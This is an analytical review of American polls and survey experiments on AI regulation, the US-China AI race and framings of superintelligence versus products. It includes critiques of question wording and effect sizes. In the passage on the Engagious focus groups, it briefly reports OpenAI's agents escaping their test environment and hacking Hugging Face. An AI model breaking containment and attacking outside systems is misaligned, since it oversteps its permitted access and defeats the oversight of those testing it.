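A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two goals. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI development, sponsored some early examples. In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 people for the institute on five versions of the argument that AI is better in American hands than in Chinese ones. Vox reported that majorities rejected every version. The institute polled another 1,040 people in late June 2024, and TIME published the results.

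America's New Majority Project, a sponsor from the other side of the debate, polled 2,000 registered voters that May with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich. *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) presents the results.

Later sponsors are more varied. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. Fox News employs a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) report on its polls, each of about 1,000 registered voters. Napolitan News Service itself paid for a question in its *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026). Change Research names no outside sponsor for its surveys.

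The last column of the table is calculated from the published results and leaves out people who were unsure.

| Date and sponsor | Reported by | The cautious answer and the alternative | Result | Cautious share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023, AI Policy Institute | Vox | Restrict how powerful models can become, even at the risk of falling behind China; or disagree | 67–14 | 83% |
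| May 2024, America's New Majority Project | America's New Majority Project | The greater risk to Americans' safety is rapid AI development at home; or China becoming the world leader | 36–43 | 46% |
| June 2024, AI Policy Institute | TIME | Use the US advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI; or build it fast to outpace China | 50–23 | 68% |
| March 2025, Change Research | Change Research | Strict rules, even if they slow innovation; or fewer rules, even if AI becomes riskier | 62–20 | 76% |
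| 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Vigers and Lall | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly; or develop it as quickly as possible | 80–9 | 90% |
| December 2025, Fox News | Balara | A careful approach to manage risks; or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80–20 | about 80% |
| March 2026, Napolitan News Service | Napolitan News Service | The bigger risk is limited regulation; or strict regulation that might let countries like China lead | 43–33 | 57% |
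| May 2026, Fox News | Balara | Protect the public; or promote innovation | 80–19 | 81% |

The cautious answer was more popular in seven of the eight polls, but its share ranged from 46% to 90%. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance cannot explain that range. Opinion may have shifted over the three years, but two polls taken only weeks apart, in May and June 2024, had opposite results. Most of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions.

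The two closest results, in May 2024 and March 2026, came from questions about which risk was greater, where both answers describe something bad. In most of the other questions, the cautious answer describes something attractive, such as safety, fairness or protecting the public. The Fox News polls, for example, offered "careful" development. Almost everyone in those polls also picked a side, whereas 23% were not sure on the Napolitan question. When undecided people have to choose, they may lean towards the answer that sounds more responsible.

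Both partisan sponsors used wording that helped their case. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI and "taking a careful controlled approach", which it explained as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach, but someone who mainly feared China could have chosen it too. America's New Majority Project began its question by telling voters that slowing AI development could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader, and gave no comparable warning about fast development.

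The institute's other question from June 2024 comes closest to testing public support for a race to superintelligence. Only 23% chose the answer that the United States should build powerful AI as fast as possible, outpace China and achieve a decisive advantage. Half preferred to use America's lead to enforce safety restrictions and tests that would keep every country from building such a system. The result shows little support for a race to dominance, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to who is ahead, because the more popular answer also assumes an American lead.

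Merely mentioning China may not change many answers. Fox News's December 2025 question named China and its May 2026 question did not, yet answers to both split about 80 to 20, though too much else differed between them to be sure. Change Research asked about innovation and competitiveness in general in March 2025, then specifically about losing the lead to China in April 2026. A majority still chose the rules, although Republicans were less supportive of them than other voters.

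Questions that dwell on China appear to have more effect. America's New Majority Project asked its voters twice whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development. In between, it asked them whether China's leadership was the greater risk and whether they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep an international agreement on AI (74% did not).

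| | Before the questions about China | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on development | 66% | 50% |
| As quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% |

The voters resemble the invented reader who turned against a testing law after a story about Chinese progress. But the poll had no comparison group that answered the same question twice without hearing about China. Some voters may have changed their answer because they took the repeated question as a sign that the pollster expected a change. Only a randomised test of messages could separate these effects. The sponsor, America's New Majority Project, advised those using the data that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions", but added that rapid development was still a minority position. Coming from this sponsor, that concession is good evidence that support for limits is real.

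The Gallup result also went against what its sponsor might have wanted, since a think tank devoted to American competitiveness gains little from a finding that only 9% put speed first. But the wording of the question favoured the rules, because Gallup asked whether to "maintain" them, which suggests that adequate rules already exist. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, which worries many people who have never thought about runaway AI.

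All these questions rest on the assumption that rules slow AI down or help China, a claim that industry lobbyists make and Abiri disputes. Respondents who don't believe this claim can choose the rules without feeling they are giving anything up. The polls may therefore overstate how much of a lead Americans would sacrifice if they were sure they had to.

### What people choose after hearing both sides

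The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to reduce the effects of one-sided wording by giving respondents a briefing and the best arguments for and against a proposal, all checked by experts from both sides. In summer 2025 it asked 1,202 adults whether AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as in hiring or health care, should have to pass a government test before use.

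The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports public views on a proposed test for biased or insecure software. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, and 77–84% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79% supported the test, compared with 81% in 2024. Many people evidently agreed with some of the industry's case and still wanted the rule. Support for this kind of test is little evidence of whether people want to slow down the development of frontier AI.

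The same survey asked about an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". Respondents heard the argument that limits on the United States could give its enemies the upper hand, and 74% supported the treaty anyway, down from 81% in 2024.

Gallup asked a different question about such weapons. When it asked whether the United States should develop them, 39% were in favour and 48% against. When it asked people to suppose that other nations developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against, according to Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. A person can consistently want a ban that binds everyone and still want American weapons if there is no ban. A rival's behaviour reversed the balance of opinion here, but not in the questions about safety rules. This may be because people see weapons as a response to a rival's weapons,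 but see safety rules as protection against something at home.

### Who Americans think is ahead

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Rankings of the best models would support the 12% who chose the United States, but some respondents may have been thinking of robots or factories, where China's position is stronger.

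The belief that China leads is also common elsewhere. In 11 of the 15 countries that Public First polled, including Canada, Britain and France, a clear majority put China ahead in AI capability, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. But people trusted models from their own country most, then those from Japan and the United States. Most people who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In a contest over products, this usage would count in America's favor, even if people think China is ahead.

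Believing that China leads in AI does not seem to make Americans care more about winning. Pew found that 41% of women and 31% of men put China ahead, but only 36% of women called an American lead extremely or very important, compared with 50% of men. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43% to 30%) and less likely to call a lead important. These figures compare groups, and the pattern may not hold for individuals within them.

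Gallup compared attitudes to AI with those of the space race. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that 15% of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years, while nearly half in 1965 thought it was ahead of Russia in space. The comparison is uneven because the AI question was about the future and the space question was about the present.

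Pew's question about AI allows a fairer comparison with Gallup's polling on the space race. In June 1965, Gallup found that 47% of people thought the United States was leading in space research and 24% thought Russia was. Among those who named one of the two countries, 66% chose the United States, compared with only 25% for AI in Pew's survey. The comparison is still inexact because Pew offered "about equally advanced" as an answer, while Gallup recorded a tie only when people volunteered it. Gallup also conducted its poll three weeks after the first American spacewalk. When it first asked the question in 1961, the public split evenly at 38% each. Confidence changed with events in space, and a striking American success in AI might likewise change opinion about who leads in AI.

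### Familiarity with AI products

RAND also asked people how familiar they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars. People who said they were more familiar attached more importance to American leadership, even after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age. RAND found no such relationship with concern about Chinese leadership. RAND suggested that many Americans who want their country to lead are thinking of the opportunities AI offers, while worry about China comes from a more general view of China as a competitor.

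If that is right, the application framing would suit people who use AI and want their country to benefit from it, while warnings about China would work about equally well on people who have and haven't used a chatbot. But RAND measured a correlation at one moment. People who already thought AI was important may have tried it for that reason, or a third factor could explain both answers. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found more support for developing AI among Americans who were wealthy, educated, male or experienced with technology. RAND adjusted for sex and education but not for income, occupation or party. Someone who works in the software industry, for example, has reasons both to know ChatGPT and to want American companies to do well.

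The contrast between the two relationships is also less secure than it looks. Suppose that each extra point of familiarity goes with a rise of 0.12 points in the importance of an American lead and 0.06 points in concern about China, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.04. The rise in importance is three standard errors from zero, which counts as statistically significant, and the rise in concern is only 1.5, which doesn't. Yet the difference between them is 0.06, and if the two errors are independent its standard error is

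√(0.04² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.057

The difference is only about one standard error, so the two relationships could be equally strong. These numbers are invented, but RAND's chart does show concern about China rising slightly with familiarity.

Age is another reason for caution about linking AI use to support for American leadership. Fox News found that voters under 30 were three times as likely to use AI every month as those aged 65 and over. Yet in Pew's survey only 26% of adults under 30 called an American lead extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. Using AI products may make people somewhat keener on American leadership than others their age, but it doesn't outweigh whatever makes older people care about it more.

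Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that optimism about AI's effect on jobs, productivity and the economy fell between 2025 and June 2026, even though use rose significantly. Trust in AI stayed low, while the share of adults who called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about it rose from 60% to 68%. This is some evidence against the idea that using AI makes people more favourable to it, but bad news about AI could have cancelled out good experiences with it. A better test would follow the same people before and after they start using a chatbot.

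### Where the parties differ

Republicans and Democrats disagree much more about the race than about safety rules.

| Question | Reported by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US lead in AI is extremely or very important (June 2026) | Pew Research Center | 34% | 54% |
| Preserving the US lead over China is a worthwhile goal (March 2025) | Change Research | 53% | 80% |
| Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly (2025) | Vigers and Lall | 88% | 79% |
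| Test AI that makes important decisions before use (summer 2025) | Program for Public Consultation | 81% | 84% |
| Protect the public before promoting innovation (May 2026) | Balara | 83% | 77% |
| Coordinate with other countries on AI regulation (May 2026) | Balara | about 60% | about 40% |

Republicans and Democrats differ by 20 points or more on questions about leading in AI or working with other countries, but by less than ten on questions about domestic safeguards. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) reports that 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats called limited regulation the bigger risk, though with 1,000 voters in the whole sample, a difference that small could be chance. Republican politicians who oppose AI rules for the sake of the race share their voters' view of the race, but this evidence suggests that their voters don't share their opposition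 to the rules.

The size of the party gap also depends on the pollster. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans agreed. Between the two polls, in September, Trump publicly refused to slow down, which may have changed some Republicans' minds, but the pollsters also offered different answer options and recruited people differently. The share of all Americans who hold this view has been steady, at 64% in the AP-NORC poll and 63% in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

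More Americans want AI regulation than trust the government to carry it out. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In figures from Stanford HAI (2026), only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate it responsibly, the lowest share of any country included and below the average of 54%. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI.

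### Opinion in China

Public surveys on these questions are scarce in China. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (China Brief, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two most prestigious. Of these students, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, yet 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. More students opposed a six-month pause in developing large AI systems (43%) than supported one (35%).

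Most of the students (60.7%) also disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 25.7% agreed. Only 17% worried that AI could threaten the human race, so most of those who wanted cooperation were presumably thinking of more ordinary dangers. More students chose surveillance and loss of privacy as the most worrying risk than chose any other.

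China Brief warns that students at two elite universities in Beijing cannot represent the whole country. Their answers on regulation and cooperation also matched the government's position, which some students may have thought it safer to repeat. The survey was anonymous, but participants had to give their WeChat accounts to be paid. Chinese respondents to a broader 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos were also optimistic about AI. Of them, 78% thought it had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans, though most people in either country had not yet used a chatbot.

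The nine questions put to the students did not cover how important they thought it was for China to lead in AI, or whether they would accept weaker safety rules to overtake the United States. Nobody can say whether the Chinese public cares more or less about winning than the American public does without answers to questions like RAND's and Pew's from a broad Chinese sample.

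## What experiments show about the effect of each framing

A poll can show that people who fear AI also want stricter rules, but not that fear is the reason. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences in several countries, found that respondents who considered AI riskier more strongly preferred regulation that puts safety ahead of innovation. Frightening articles might increase support for such regulation, or people who distrust large companies might fear AI and want rules whatever they read. The correlations in RAND's survey don't establish causes either.

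Random assignment avoids this problem. If a computer randomly assigns each person an article to read, the groups will on average be alike in age, party, distrust of companies and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance can explain, the articles caused the difference.

### Three articles about an arms race

An experiment by Zhang and Dafoe comes closest to testing talk of a US-China race. It was part of a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. All of them first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The others read one of three continuations:

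- Nationalist (505 people): Some military and industry leaders want the government to invest much more in AI and work with technology companies to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo from a National Security Council official says China has a "21st Century Manhattan Project" that could get it there first.
- Arms-race risk (493 people): The two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they do not fully understand or control, which could cause a catastrophe such as a rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk calls competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
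- Common humanity (492 people): The warning is the same, word for word, but the quotation comes from Stephen Hawking. He says AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that with proper management researchers can create AI "for the good of the world".

Everyone then rated two statements, in random order, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this makes the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this means giving up some American advantages.

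The mean scores in the table are calculated from the published answers, with "don't know" counted as an average answer, as in Zhang and Dafoe's analysis.

| Article | Agree with more military AI | Disagree with more military AI | Mean score for more military AI | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49.4% | 13.8% | 0.61 | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 0.54 | 45.9% |
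| Arms-race risk | 46.1% | 19.8% | 0.45 | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 0.60 | 51.2% |

Only the arms-race-risk article had a statistically significant effect, and only on military investment. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the online version of the chapter, reports that the article lowered agreement by 27%, but the share of respondents who agreed fell by only about three percentage points. The 27% is the fall in the mean score, from 0.61 to 0.45, divided by the control group's mean. That percentage depends on how the answers are numbered. On a scale from 1 to 5 instead of −2 to +2, the same answers would have given a fall from 3.61 to 3.45, or less than 5%.

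The size of the effect is also very uncertain. A rough calculation from the published answers gives a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.30 points for the fall, or 5% to 50% of the control group's score. Accounting for the survey's weighting, which this calculation ignores, would probably widen the interval. Zhang and Dafoe also tested three articles on two statements, and making six comparisons raised the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The result has a p-value of about 0.015 on the same rough calculation, which is above the 0.0083 threshold set by a strict correction for six comparisons.

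Another reason for caution is that the common-humanity article contained the same warning about an arms race but had almost no effect on readers' views on military investment. Musk's line about a world war may have moved readers, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have reassured them. The difference could also be partly due to chance. If changing a quotation can remove an effect, one article cannot represent a whole framing.

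The other results do not show that nationalist messages are harmless or useless. With about 500 people per group, the survey could reliably detect only differences between groups of about nine percentage points or more, and many real framing effects could be smaller. In this sample, people who read the nationalist article were slightly less supportive of military investment than the control group.

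Many respondents saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. Across the whole sample, the correlation between their ratings of the two statements was only −0.05. Among those who read about the risks of an arms race, it was −0.12, which is still weak, though GovAI concluded that this group was more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive.

For the question of race framing, the experiment's main limitation is that everyone, including the control group, first read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding further arguments to a race story, not the effect of the race story itself. If the opening text made everyone more willing to spend money on military AI, comparing the groups could not have shown it. The race was also military, and none of the articles mentioned superintelligence or a contest for customers.

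### Benefits, dangers and distraction

In May 2024, researchers tested longer articles about AI's benefits and risks on about 3,000 Americans. The control group (1,330 people) read only a definition of AI. Another group (829) also read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", about better medical diagnosis, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. A third (877) read a parallel article about dangers in the same areas, such as serious errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write. Answers in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

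| Question | Effect of the article on benefits | Effect of the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life is positive | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant effect | +0.31 |

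The article on risks had larger effects than the article on benefits, and only the article on risks changed opinions of regulation. This is relevant to the application framing, because it suggests that telling people about useful products makes them like AI more without making them want fewer rules. Both articles are about AI in everyday life, however, and neither is about China or superintelligence. (The effects on the second and third questions are identical in the published text, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

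The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so the people who remained in the other two groups were probably more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, which could have distorted comparisons with it. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the same cutoff applied to both groups. Their support for developing AI differed by 0.91 points, or about 15% of the scale's range.

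The length of the message probably matters too. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), a single sentence about AI made little difference to support for its development. Support was 59% among people who saw a positive sentence, 55% among those who saw a negative one saying that AI could "spell the end of humanity", and 58% among those who saw neither.

Some critics of the superintelligence-race framing worry that stories about extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with survey experiments and published the results in 2025. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, reports that stories about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. But a story about existential risk need not involve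 a race, and readers told that China might reach superintelligence first could respond with a different fear.

### An economic argument from both sides

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested competing messages about automation, AI and the economy on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read a statement by a fictional politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two.

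Among people shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered this by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. The balanced statement's effect is close to the sum of the other two (4.1), as if readers had added up the arguments, which is what Chong and Druckman's model of attitudes would predict. However, each estimate has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the close match is partly luck.

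The optimistic statement made people about eight percentage points more likely to give pro-market arguments about AI, a larger effect than it had on whether they wanted government intervention. A company that presents AI as a source of jobs may therefore change how people talk about the technology more than what they want from the government. Battiston and colleagues also found that each message had more influence on people who had held the opposite view of AI, which brought optimists and pessimists closer together.

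The experiment also measured behaviour by letting participants choose one of three petitions and then sign it on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered the share willing to sign a petition by about three percentage points. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only around 3% did. This gap suggests that survey answers are a poor guide to political action, and nearly every other study of framing and AI measures only survey answers.

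### Message tests and focus groups

Campaigners also run experiments to find out which words work. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 people in the United States, of whom 7,867 took part in three randomised survey experiments. The institute, a non-profit that advises campaigners on communication, tested messages about bias in AI. These included an explanation that an AI system is only as good as its data, calls for fairer rules, and criticism of corporate profits. The control group read no message.

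The reported effects were modest. A message that compared AI to an "echo" of society's biases and of the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% compared with the control group. A version that mentioned only bias raised it by 1.75%. Telling people that AI can "amplify" bias lowered belief that AI is unbiased by about 4%. The surveys also asked about support for regulation, but the published graphs show only changes in what people understood about AI, which can change without affecting their support for regulation.

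FrameWorks Institute tested 32 messages in the three experiments. Even if none of them worked, one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance if each were tested on a single question, and the surveys asked many. The stronger findings should be retested before anyone bases a campaign on them. None of the messages concerned China or superintelligence, so the research provides little evidence about the US-China rivalry.

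Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which both subjects came up. In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm played scripts about AI to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which passages they like.

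The July script argued that people should fear catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August script, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping their test environment and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the real incident had made future catastrophes believable. First-round participants had supported the script's proposed safeguards, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Fear of superintelligence may therefore do little to increase support for specific rules that people already like.

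Conservatives were more worried than liberals that China would get hold of chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also objected that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Opponents of AI rules hope people will raise this objection, but most of these men went on to support a binding international agreement that would cover China too, rather than an unregulated American race.

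A script against regulation promising great gains in health, food production and the economy did badly. Participants did not believe many of its claims, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. The application framing does not need such grand promises, and "this model is cheaper" would be easier to believe than "this model will cure ageing".

Focus groups like these can reveal objections that survey designers had not thought of, but they do not measure effects, and these had no control group. The July and August participants may have differed, and news about the incident was spreading between the rounds. Engagious also changed the script in other ways, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these differences could have improved the response. Participants also hear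 one another, so one confident speaker can sway the rest.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare the superintelligence-race framing with the application framing, or to randomly vary whether a story using either one mentions China. The closest current study is *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* (2025), a trial registered by Betai and Chen at George Washington University. They planned to give 3,500 to 4,000 online workers, mainly in low- and middle-income countries, one of six texts about AI or no text, and to measure outcomes including support for regulation and for international cooperation. One text covers both geopolitical competition and global inequality in AI, so the trial could not separate the effects of the two topics. None of the texts is about superintelligence. No results are public yet.

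Zhang and Dafoe's survey hints at what a direct comparison might find. After reading a description of AI with five examples of its uses, such as translation or diagnosing disease, 41% of Americans supported developing it and 22% opposed it. The same people were later asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. 31% supported developing that and 27% opposed it. People seem to prefer useful tools to a machine that can replace them. But they were not randomly assigned to read one description or the other. Everyone answered both questions, with others in between, and neither question mentioned a race.

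A direct test would need at least five groups.

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about AI |
| Superintelligence, no China | Leading laboratories are racing to build a superhuman system that would give its owner lasting dominance |
| Superintelligence, China | The same story, with American and Chinese laboratories as the rivals |
| Products, no China | AI companies are competing for customers with cheaper and more useful products |
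| Products, China | The same story, with American and Chinese companies as the rivals |

The articles should be equally long and come from the same source. Each framing needs several versions by different writers, so that the result doesn't depend on a quotation from Musk or Hawking. After reading, participants would answer questions about how much they worry about AI and which dangers worry them, whether companies should have to test powerful models before release, how much the government should spend on AI, and whether the United States should cooperate with China on safety. The question about cooperation should come last, because it mentions China and would otherwise introduce the subject to people who had not read about it.

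Crossing the framings with China matters because a race to superintelligence contains two threats, the machine and the rival. Suppose that 70% of the control group support compulsory safety tests. In this invented example, the other groups answer as follows:

| | China not mentioned | China mentioned | Effect of mentioning China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 78% | 70% | −8 points |
| Products | 71% | 69% | −2 points |

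In this example, fear of superintelligence raises support by eight points and fear of China lowers it by eight. A researcher who tested only the superintelligence story with China in it would therefore find 70% support, the same as in the control group, and might wrongly conclude that the framing has no effect. The effect of mentioning China is also six points larger in one story than in the other, a difference that political campaigns could exploit. A lobbyist who opposed the tests would benefit from mentioning China whenever superintelligence came up, while a campaigner for them would benefit from talking about superintelligence alone.

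The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups when about half of people support a policy, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

people. For a difference of five percentage points (d = 0.05), that is 1,600 per group, or 8,000 in all. Detecting a five-point difference between two effects, such as those in the last column of the table, takes about twice as many people in each of the four article groups. This is more than Zhang and Dafoe could afford to test in a survey on many subjects, but Battiston and colleagues' sample was already over 11,000.

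Researchers should then ask the same people the same questions a few weeks later, without showing them another article. Some would not reply, so the first sample would need to be even larger. If frightened readers were more likely than the others to drop out, the groups would also no longer be comparable.

A version of the experiment in China, with the United States as the rival, would help show whether the results apply outside America. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation of AI and American respondents had no clear preference, while respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation. A story about a foreign rival might increase support for a treaty in one country and suspicion of it in another.

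### One article compared with years of news

Even a well-designed experiment would probably test a single article that participants have to read. It can overstate the article's effect, because people uninterested in AI would ordinarily skip it. It can also understate the effect of a framing that people encounter every week for years, if repetition makes the idea familiar. By 2026, even the control group has heard of a race with China, so a small effect could mean that the story is unpersuasive or that it persuaded most people long ago.

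Effects may also fade. The experiments on AI described above mostly measured opinions minutes after people had read a text. GovAI suggested testing newspaper opinion articles or videos instead of short messages, and cited research by Coppock and colleagues (2018) that found long-lasting effects from opinion articles on other subjects. It is unknown whether an article about superintelligence would have such an effect, since readers might forget it within days or be reminded of it by later AI incidents.

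Competing messages make the effects even harder to predict. In one day, a person may see a warning about superintelligence, an advertisement for a chatbot and a senator talking about China. Battiston and colleagues put both sides of an argument into one text, but outside a survey people choose many of their own sources. Someone who follows only technology investors may hear about China every day but rarely about losing control of AI.

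A framing can also affect policy without changing public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. Talk of a race with China could likewise change policy by persuading a few dozen officials who decide on chip exports or military budgets, even if a survey of 10,000 Americans found no effect.
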